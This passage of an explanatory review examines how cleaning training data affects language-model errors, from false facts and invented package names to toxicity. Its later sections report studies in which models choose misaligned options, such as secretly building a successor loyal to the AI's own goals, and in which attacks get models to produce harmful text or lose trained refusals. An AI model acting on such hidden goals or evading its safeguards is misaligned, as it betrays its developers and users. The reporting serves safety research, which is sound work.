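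| Accurate mentions before filtering | One left | None left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 32% | 4% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.03% |

If a small corpus correctly states 400 facts once and 300 facts twice, it has 1,000 mentions and a singleton rate of 40%. On average, the filter leaves 800 mentions, of which 416 are singletons, so the rate rises to 52%. It also removes every mention of 92 facts, which the model now has to guess, even though the corpus was accurate both before and after filtering.

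The filter can do harm even if the corpus contains errors. The table is for a corpus in which each of many birthdays appears once and 5% of them are wrong. It shows how a model with perfect memory would answer questions about these people, assuming that its guesses are always wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| After filtering, if the model guesses | 76% | 24% | 0% |
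| After filtering, if the model abstains | 76% | 0% | 24% |

If the model guesses, deleting the false birthdays doesn't reduce errors, and deleting true ones adds 19 points of errors. If the model abstains, the same filter eliminates false answers, but accuracy still falls by 19 points. Base models tend to guess, so this filter would probably increase confabulation for facts that a corpus states only once. For facts with ten or more accurate mentions, it would lose almost nothing and could prevent many copied errors.

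### Removing true facts to save memory

Deleting accurate text can also help if the corpus contains more facts than the model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store at most about two bits per parameter, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) found a similar figure for tiny models. One birthday takes about 8.5 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 365. A model with 110 million parameters could store about 26 million birthdays if it stored nothing else.

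If the corpus contains the birthdays of 52 million people, the model could store half of them exactly and nothing about the others, which would make it right about half the time. Or it could spread its memory evenly, at about 4.25 bits per person. That would narrow each birthday down to about 19 dates, so the model would be right only about 5% of the time.

Both arrangements have an average pretraining loss of 4.25 bits per birthday. The loss in the first is zero for half the birthdays and 8.5 bits for the rest, while in the second it is 4.25 bits for every birthday. The training objective therefore doesn't favor the more accurate arrangement, at least in this idealized case. Removing half of the birthdays from the corpus would favor it, because the model would then have enough memory for each one that remained.

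*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for models that judge whether claims are true. The limit applies to arbitrary facts when true claims are rare among the possible ones, even if the model saw every true claim in training. A model that retains *B* bits per fact and accepts every true claim must also accept at least a fraction 2<sup>−*B*</sup> of the false ones. At 4.25 bits per birthday, that is about 5%, or 19 of the 364 wrong dates for each person. At 8.5 bits, it is about one wrong date per person. Raising the threshold for accepting a claim doesn't avoid the limit, because the model would then also reject more true claims.

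*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) tests whether pruning training data helps models memorize facts. It finds that models fall short of the accuracy their capacity allows whenever the training facts contain more information than the models can store. The shortfall is larger when the corpus mentions some facts far more often than others.

The method uses the model's loss to choose what to keep. A fact that the model can't learn keeps a high loss while taking up capacity, so the method skips it. It also emphasizes rare but learnable facts, which evens out how often the model sees each one. On artificial data, pruning raised accuracy to the limit set by the model's capacity.

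Ye and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Small, which has 110 million parameters, from scratch on Wikipedia text. With pruning, it memorized 1.3 times as many facts as with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text. The larger model has about 12 times as many parameters but memorized only about 1.3 times as many facts as the small one did with standard training, so something besides capacity probably limited it too. It may have seen many of the facts too few times to learn them.

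A related experiment suggests that a model can fail almost completely to learn facts that are rare in its training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes models trained on a mixture of web text and biographies. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the models memorized almost none of them. Pruning less useful text could raise the share of a rare kind of fact above such a threshold.

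Pruning by loss keeps a false birthday that the model learns easily and removes a true one that it can't learn. *Cram Less to Fit More* reports more correct answers, but that result doesn't show how often the model gives a false answer when it could decline.

### Lowering the probability of likely falsehoods

Common facts can also interfere with rare ones. *PretrainRL* gives the example of a corpus in which "Brand A's shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B's shoes are blue". A model can complete nearly all of these sentences correctly by writing "red" after "shoes are", regardless of the brand. It then gets Brand B wrong, even though every sentence in the corpus is true.

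The method leaves the corpus as it is and trains the model to avoid its own most likely mistakes:

1. Give the model questions with known answers, and collect its most probable answers to each.
2. For each type of question, list the 20 answers that come up most often.
3. Pair the right answer to each question with five wrong ones drawn at random from the list.
4. Train the model to make the right answer in each pair more likely relative to the wrong one. At the same time, train it on the right answer by ordinary next-word prediction.

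Despite the method's name, the experiments applied it to base models that had already finished their original pretraining. In one case, the model had to say what the town of Yungay is the capital of. The right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among its candidates, with a probability of about 10<sup>−32</sup>. The model had stored some trace of the fact but would almost never have given it.

The table shows accuracy on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects.

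| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| Pairs only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Right answers only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| Both | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

Training on the pairs alone lowered accuracy in all three models, although it raised accuracy on a second benchmark. When a popular wrong answer becomes less likely, another wrong answer may replace it instead of the right one. For the two Qwen models, about two thirds of the improvement came from training on the right answers. Llama3-8B improved only with both kinds of training.

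The training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so the gains probably reflect how well the models learned those particular facts. The method also requires a correct answer to every question, so a developer needs the same knowledge they would need to correct false statements in a corpus.

Assuming Qwen3-4B answered every PopQA question, its rate of false answers fell from about 87% to 62%. A model that learned to say "I don't know" could lower that rate further without becoming more accurate. *PretrainRL* rejects that approach because it hides the missing knowledge and can make a model decline too often. But a model that is still wrong on 62% of questions would mislead users less if it declined to answer some of them.

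The training also had side effects. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 71.8 to 66.1 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6 to 81.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its score barely changed on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and rose from 14.5 to 17.2 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems.

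## Tracing false statements back to the training corpus

Most of the experiments so far changed the training data and measured how a model's answers changed. Researchers can also work backward, by collecting false answers and searching the training text for their sources. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, did this for several kinds of error. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks, such as writing code and summarizing news, and used programs to check about 150,000 responses. They then sorted some of the false statements into three types:

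- **Type A:** the corpus contains the correct fact, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the corpus contains the false statement, or a true one that becomes false out of context.
- **Type C:** the corpus contains neither.

The types can overlap. If a corpus includes news articles that give Hawaii as Barack Obama's birthplace and conspiracy sites that give Kenya, a model that answers "Kenya" makes an error that is both Type A and Type B. Type B is the closest to a copied error, but it also includes true statements taken out of context. Type C errors come from generalization, as do Type A errors with no false source.

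### Invented software packages

Programmers often build on packages, which are collections of other people's code. Ravichander and colleagues took 1,085 "how to" questions about Python from a programming forum and asked the models to answer them by writing programs. They then checked whether each package the programs used was listed in the Python Package Index, the main public list. For the eight models whose errors they traced, an average of 4% to 7% of the packages in a response were not on the list. The table shows how many of the unlisted packages' names they found in a training corpus.

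| Model | Corpus searched | Invented names found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 54% to 85% for Llama-3-70B and from about 28% to 50% for OLMo. Only OLMo's developers had published its training data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections of web text for the other models. Those searches may have missed names that were in a Llama model's training data but not in C4, or found names that were in OpenWebText but not in GPT-4's training data.

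Even a genuine match often isn't label noise. Ravichander and colleagues read the matching documents for five packages per model and found several legitimate sources for the names:

- a module that exists only inside one project's own code
- a package that the index lists under a different name
- a package that its developers have deprecated
- a class or function inside another package
- code in a language other than Python

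Some of the names that the check flagged as invented may not be mistakes. One was "rest_framework", which programmers import after installing a package that the index lists as "djangorestframework". Other flagged names, such as "your_module" and "my_class", look like placeholders from tutorials, which readers are supposed to replace with their own names.

This text is correct where it appears, so there would be no reason for a fact-checking program to remove it. Removing it anyway would delete examples of working code. Ravichander and colleagues don't report what share of the matches had legitimate sources, so we can't tell from their figures how many invented packages came from false statements. The share that did could be far below the 38% to 72% in the table.

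Models still often invented packages in a newer test. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages suggested by eight models, some of them very small, did not exist. That rate would have been 32.3% if modules that come with Python itself had counted as invented. Adding retrieved reference material to the prompt lowered the rate from 24.7% to 11.5% without any change to the training data.

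### Senators and impossible meetings

For another task, Ravichander and colleagues asked models whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. They chose only combinations for which the answer was no. The models had to start with yes or no, and a model that said yes then had to name the senator, so it falsely claimed that someone had attended that college.

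The analysis covered 500 instances from OLMo and five Llama models. An error counted as Type B only if the senator's name appeared with the wrong college and a sample of ten such documents supported the claim. For the Llama models, C4 commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the correct college. Many of the errors were therefore Type A, and adding the correct fact to the corpus would not have helped because it was already there.

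False statements in the corpus were even less likely to explain the models' accounts of impossible meetings. Ravichander and colleagues paired historical figures whose lives didn't overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and asked the models for details of their "famous meeting". They examined 100 false accounts from each of three models and counted an error as Type B if both names appeared anywhere in the same document. This test was generous, since a list of famous Europeans would pass it, but they still rarely found a match.

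The false premise came from the question, and some models rejected it much more often than others. OLMo described a meeting in 66% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 4% and GPT-4 in almost none. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that the better models' later training may explain the difference. If so, developers can prevent this kind of error without finding or removing any false text.

### Misread articles

When a model summarizes an article, it has the correct information in its input. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 false statements from the summaries of the more accurate models. In 83% of them, the model had misread the article, for example by confusing two people. In the other 17%, it had added information that wasn't in the article.

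Most of the additions came from OLMo, so the researchers examined another 50 of its errors and found that 46% were additions. These often included a date or other time detail. For each addition that made a checkable claim, they read ten related documents from Dolma, OLMo's training data, and found no support for any of the claims. Ten documents are a tiny part of Dolma, so a source may exist elsewhere in it, but they found no sign that OLMo was copying falsehoods.

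A similar test covered terms that models had wrongly added or substituted in simplified texts. Of the terms that could be checked, 65% appeared in the training data. These matches can mislead, because almost any ordinary word or name appears somewhere in a large corpus, whether or not the corpus contains the false statement.

### From a match to a cause

To show that a passage caused an error, researchers would have to remove the passage, retrain the model and see whether the error disappeared. Ravichander and colleagues did not do this and describe such causal tests as future work. They also searched for facts as the models had stated them, which misses facts that a corpus only implies.

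Searching has since become much faster. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that shows word-for-word matches between a response from OLMo and the model's full training data, several trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds. The matches can help a user find the source of a claim and judge whether it is reliable, but a matching passage may not be what led the model to write those words.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared ordinary text search with a gradient-based method for tracing a model's answers back to a corpus of over 160 billion tokens. The second method estimates which examples influenced an answer by using gradients, which measure how training on an example would change the model. Text search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact, while the gradient method was better at finding examples that affected the model's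 prediction. The two methods' results became more alike as models got larger and trained on more text.

A false answer can also come from associations between words in true text. In an example from *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), OLMo was asked for singers born in New York and listed singers who weren't. The paper proposes that the model responded to the phrase "successful singer" and the first letters of a name, "El", and ignored "born in New York". These associations could be traced to Dolma, but they can arise without any document that gives a false birthplace.

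A model can also wrongly give a common fact in place of a rarer one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that OLMo's error rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of how much more common the competing fact was. On that pattern, an increase from 10 to 100 times as common would add about as many errors as an increase from equally common to 10 times as common. Removing false statements would not change this imbalance.

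### How often the corpus mentions a fact

A model can get a fact wrong even when its training corpus contains that fact, so several researchers have tested whether the number of mentions predicts the model's errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, asked OLMo about 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents in Dolma that mention both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. The logarithm of this count correlated strongly with the probability of a correct answer (*r* = 0.93).

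The count is less useful for predicting whether the model will get a particular fact right. The best rule for English predicted a correct answer if at least 108 documents mentioned both terms, and it was right for 82% of the facts. But OLMo answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have worked almost as well.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, found a similar limitation with a simpler method, counting how often short sequences of tokens from questions and answers appeared in the RedPajama models' 1.3 trillion tokens of training data. Counts for the question predicted whether the answer would be right with a score of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor.

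Combining the counts with the model's probability helped a little. On TriviaQA, adding the counts raised the accuracy of one simple classifier from 77.3% to 78.1%. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, its accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, but accuracy varied widely between runs, and a single cutoff on the model's probability had already reached 64%. Some of the errors that the counts helped detect were formatting failures, in which the model wrote "Q:" instead of an answer, rather than plausible falsehoods.

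Exact wording is a poor measure of whether a corpus covers a subject, because a word-for-word search may find nothing even when the corpus contains the answer. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues found that 44% of the five-token sequences in NQ-Open's questions didn't appear in the training data, many of them as ordinary as "asked king to send him". Models therefore have to answer many questions whose wording they have never seen.

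The effect of frequency is much clearer when facts range from obscure to famous. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate on questions with common answers as on questions with rare ones. Giving the model a relevant passage weakened the effect.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, found an even larger difference in much larger models. They gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them. They couldn't search the models' training data, so they used citation counts as a stand-in for how often the data mentioned a paper. Highly cited papers did appear more often in two public corpora.

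An answer's score was the share of names that the model invented or left out, among all the names in the true author list and the model's answer combined.

| Model | Papers with 0–2 citations | Papers with over 4,096 citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | over 98% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 98% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 98% | 16.9% |

More than a third of the 1.9 million papers in the full dataset had at most two citations. The share of invented names in each model's answers followed the same trend, so missing names don't explain it. For papers with one author, the models gave an average of 2.5 names, 2.3 of them false. However, the prompt required a list of names and didn't let the models say they didn't know, so an ordinary chatbot might invent fewer.

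### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

Zhong and colleagues also had GPT-4o pick each paper's true list of authors from four options. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. They conclude that the model had usually stored something about the authors but couldn't retrieve their names without help.

Alternatively, GPT-4o may have recognized which researchers work on the subject in the title, without having learned who wrote the paper. When a wrong option replaced one author with a real collaborator of the first author, the score fell, as expected if this were true, but it stayed well above chance.

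Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested recall more directly, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the preceding passage from the original article, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For instance, a model might have to say which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, and where Oasis played its first concert.

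GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of those. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11% or 12%. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 63% of the obscure facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones.

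Assuming the models trained on Wikipedia, these failures are Type A errors. A model fails the test if it misses any of the four questions, so the failure rate is higher than the rate of wrong answers to single questions. Wikipedia also covers relatively well-known subjects, and the models may have stored far fewer facts from the rest of the web. But for facts like the ones tested, reasoning before answering helped a lot, whereas a more accurate corpus would probably have helped little.

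### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so one false statement can lead to another. Zhang, Press and colleagues designed the questions about senators to study this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). A model that starts with "yes" then has to name a senator. When asked about the resulting claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%.

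*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how false claims cluster in longer answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model made a false claim after 29% of its true ones, which implies about 50% after false ones.

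The larger models were still more accurate overall. On one set of questions, evidence supported 37% of the smallest model's claims and 75% of a 32-billion-parameter model's claims. Errors may also cluster because some parts of a subject are harder than others. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking only at answers with both true and false claims, and the pattern remained.

If the effect is causal, cleaning the data could prevent other errors besides the copied ones. Suppose that a false claim raises the chance that the next one is false from 29% to 50%, and affects later claims only through that next one. Preventing four copied errors would then prevent about one more error on average.

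However, an experiment by Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, suggests that replacing a model's first error may reduce later errors even if the replacement is also wrong. They collected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there, the share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well. Among the 97 answers where the model continued in both cases, 55% had no later errors after the correct fact and 61% had none after the new wrong one.

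They had selected answers that already contained later errors, so almost any change might have lowered the rate. When asked again in a fresh prompt, the models got only 2 of the 111 questions right, so they weren't justifying claims they could recognize as false, unlike the models that Zhang, Press and colleagues tested. The result may not apply to subjects that a model usually gets right, because most of the answers came from one small model and the questions were deliberately obscure.

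Sadi and colleagues also tested false statements in the prompt by giving models short texts with one planted falsehood, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, and asking about it. They compared Pythia and Mamba, two families of models that differ in design but were trained on the same corpus. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases, and the Mamba model of the same size did so in 566. The worked examples in the prompt included an instruction to answer only from the text, so the models were partly following instructions when they repeated the falsehood. Still, the false answers came from the prompt, and the difference between the models can't have come from their training data.

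### How many errors could perfect cleaning remove?

None of these searches measured what share of all false answers are copied. We can, however, calculate how that share would depend on the corpus. Let *s* be the singleton rate, which Kalai and colleagues use to estimate how often a question concerns a fact that the corpus lacks. Let *f* be the share of false statements about the facts that it does cover. The expected share of false answers is:

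$$\text{false answers}=s+(1-s)f$$

The first term counts errors of generalization and the second counts copied errors. The formula assumes that the model remembers everything, samples its answers in proportion to the statements it read, and always guesses wrong about missing facts. It also assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them. Perfect cleaning means correcting every false statement without deleting any true ones, which reduces *f* to zero. The figures below are only illustrative.

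| Singleton rate | False statements about covered facts | Errors of generalization | Copied errors | Total before cleaning | Total after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 4% | 24% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 24% | 44% | 20% |
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| 1% | 30% | 1% | 30% | 31% | 1% |

The first row could describe birthdays, where many people appear only once and few of the dates are wrong. Even perfect cleaning removes only a sixth of the false answers there. The last row could describe a widely discussed subject with a common misconception, where cleaning removes about 97% of the false answers. Mohri and colleagues checked web pages on four academic subjects and found few statements contradicting the right answer, so those subjects are closer to the 5% rows. Disputed health claims can have error rates well above 30%.

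If the false statements were spread evenly over the facts, a model that always gives its most likely answer would make no copied errors in any row, even before cleaning. Krestnikov found that models somewhat favor correct answers over scattered errors, so the formula may overestimate how often models copy scattered errors. The formula is more realistic for a single repeated misconception.

The largest omission is failed recall. Suppose the model also gets 10% of the covered questions wrong because it can't retrieve what it has stored, and still copies errors at the same rate on the rest. Cleaning would then lower the total from 31.6% to 28% in the first row and from 37.6% to 10.9% in the last. Nearly all the errors remaining in the last row would concern facts that the corpus states correctly.

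## Filtering harmful text and later misbehavior

Developers also filter out text that is harmful rather than false. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining and later trained the model further for safety. If removing false statements can reduce false answers, removing abusive or dangerous text might reduce misbehavior in the same way.

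Filtering harmful text differs from cleaning out errors because harmful text usually isn't label noise. "The capital of France is Copenhagen" teaches a wrong answer, but an abusive forum post is an accurate example of how people write on that forum. The post causes harm only if the model writes to its users in the same way. A model may also need to read some abuse to learn to recognize it, which it must do to avoid it. Similarly, the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained learned to recognize false statements only when their training data contained some.

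### Text about AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether models behave worse because their training data describes AI systems behaving badly, in science fiction or safety research. It compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one of these models, the documents showed AI systems choosing harmful actions, and for the other, good ones.

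The filter dropped any document with a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also dropped documents that contained both a word for an intelligent machine and a negative word such as "deceives". In total, the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining ones. Many of the most common triggers were ordinary technical terms such as "machine learning", so the filter removed neutral text about AI as well as hostile portrayals.

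The researchers measured misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers and users want, with 4,174 two-option questions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column shows results on the article questions after further training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

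| Training text | Base model, articles | Base model, textbooks | After further training, articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad AI behavior | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Unfiltered, plus good AI behavior | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, plus good AI behavior | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% |

Filtering alone lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices on the article questions by 14 percentage points, while adding good examples lowered it by 36. With the good examples already in the corpus, filtering lowered the rate by only 5 more points. After further training the difference was 2 points, and without the instruction to be harmless, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, at 15.6% against 13.2%. Tice and colleagues conclude that the extra benefit doesn't justify the work of filtering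 or the risk of losing useful text. For the base model, though, the 5 points were more than half of the misaligned choices that remained after adding good examples.

The unfiltered base model's 45% is close to the 50% that random guessing would give, so the model had little preference either way. The score doesn't mean that it would misbehave nearly half the time. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, because a full run took about 20,000 GPU hours, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

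The good examples closely resembled the test. The models improved much less when the researchers instead added stories with friendly AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The researchers suggest that the stories were mostly plot and scenery, or that lessons from everyday settings didn't carry over to high-stakes ones. The results on the textbook questions show that the models learned more from the synthetic documents than the answers to particular questions, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

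Many of the good examples also describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and then rejects it. The filter would probably have deleted such documents because they mention both AI and deception. A developer who wants a model to learn why an action is wrong may have to keep some text that describes the action.

General ability fell modestly. After further training, the unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven standard benchmarks, the filtered model 48%, and the model with good examples throughout 45%. Adding the good examples only in a final billion tokens, half of them synthetic, gave an average of 47%. With this approach, the misalignment rate was 0.9% for the base model and 9.4% after further training.

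*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model with between 10 million and 1.8 billion added tokens of synthetic text intended to suppress misalignment. Ten million tokens had little effect. Every amount from 100 million up kept misalignment well below the baseline, but within that range, larger amounts did not reliably work better.

The model trained on text about bad AI behavior was the most misaligned base model in the table, yet after further training it chose the misaligned option less often than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. Timing mattered. When they added the same kind of documents only in the final billion tokens, the model chose the misaligned option 42.6% of the time after further training, more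 often than the unfiltered model did.

### Toxic text that makes detoxification easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found the same pattern with toxic language. They trained billion-parameter models on C4, the collection of filtered web text, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied the posts' share of the corpus from 0% to 25%. A separate program rated the toxicity of each model's writing from 0 to 100.

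They also tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic: a prompt asking for respectful language, fine-tuning on good responses, preference training on pairs of better and worse responses, and steering. Steering shifts some of the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity each time the model writes a word. The table shows toxicity on one set of prompts, with the model's loss on ordinary web text in brackets. A higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

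| Method | Trained on C4 only | Trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Prompt | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| Preference training | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Without any correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text. With each of the corrections, it was less toxic. Strong steering reduced its toxicity to 2.6 but greatly increased its loss. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. The 4chan model was still less toxic, 16.3 against 19.8, and had a much lower loss.

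Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction for feature *i*, with length one, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\text{entanglement}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

A feature's entanglement is 0 when its direction is perpendicular to all the others, so that steering along it affects no other feature, and 1 when it lies along the same line as another feature's direction, so that changing one changes both. In a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, and its entanglement fell toward the average as the feature became more common. If toxicity is rare in a clean corpus, its direction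 may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity would disturb them too.

Results from the larger models gave some support for this. Simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal activations of the model trained with 25% 4chan text than from those of the clean model. But the benefit for steering peaked at 10%, and Li and colleagues warn that the best percentage would differ for other models.

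They also tested attacks designed to make the models produce harmful text. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. The test used only 200 prompts, so that difference could be due to chance. Without steering, both rates were at least 80%.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also found that removing harmful text could backfire. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. They then trained all the models to refuse harmful requests, and afterward the models almost never complied with one. To see how well the refusals lasted, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety.

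After the mathematics training, the model trained on all the web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The model trained only on documents with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of mildly harmful documents, which explained the risks or the historical context, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons based on those dialogues lowered it to 20.0%.

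Maini and colleagues argue that filtering failed because a model that has never read harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. Their results also show that safety training can hide differences between corpora until someone trains the model again. They got the best rate, about 8%, by also marking unsafe passages with a special tag during pretraining and steering the model away from text likely to carry that tag. Allen-Zhu and Li handled junk similarly, by marking the useful documents instead of deleting the rest.

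*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports clearer benefits from cleaning. It describes rewriting a corpus to remove toxic language while keeping its meaning. Models trained on the rewritten text were substantially less toxic but wrote slightly worse, and strong rewriting could remove sarcasm and emotion along with the toxicity. Developers might accept that loss in a customer-service model but not in one meant to understand fiction.

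Cleaning may also leave some harmful output with no obvious source. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators produced more unsafe pictures as the share of unsafe training pictures rose, but still produced some when there were none in the training data. With real photographs, the rate at zero was 23.1%. In another test, replacing the text encoder, which interprets the user's request, with one called SafeCLIP lowered the rate to 9.6%, so part of the problem came from outside the filtered data. Fine-tuning the generators on only safe pictures then reduced the benefit of filtering, possibly because it made them better at producing realistic images of every kind.

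Researchers disagree about when to add safety examples. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models benefited when the examples were added at the start of pretraining or after the first 20%. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding them late had the largest effect on base models, but adding them throughout worked best once the models were trained further.

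### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering works better when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The models again had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A more selective filter, used for the last stage of training, passed those documents to a trained classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless.

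The researchers tested the models on questions about related but less dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

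The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Models whose knowledge researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much. But the filtered models could still use the information if it was in the prompt, so filtering alone would not stop a model that can search the web from using it.

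O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why filtering worked here but not for toxicity. Precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and a model can't work it out once those are gone. A tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. This hypothesis fits the results of Maini and Li. Losing facts is the goal when filtering text about weapons, but it is a drawback when a filter deletes the only mention of someone's birthday.

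O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training text, hoping the models would learn it in place of the true facts. This worked no better than filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them exploit clues in the questions. The researchers had also altered each document separately, so the falsehoods were probably not consistent with each other. The result fits the evidence that consistent errors mislead a model more than scattered ones.

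### Wrong answers that lead to wider misbehavior

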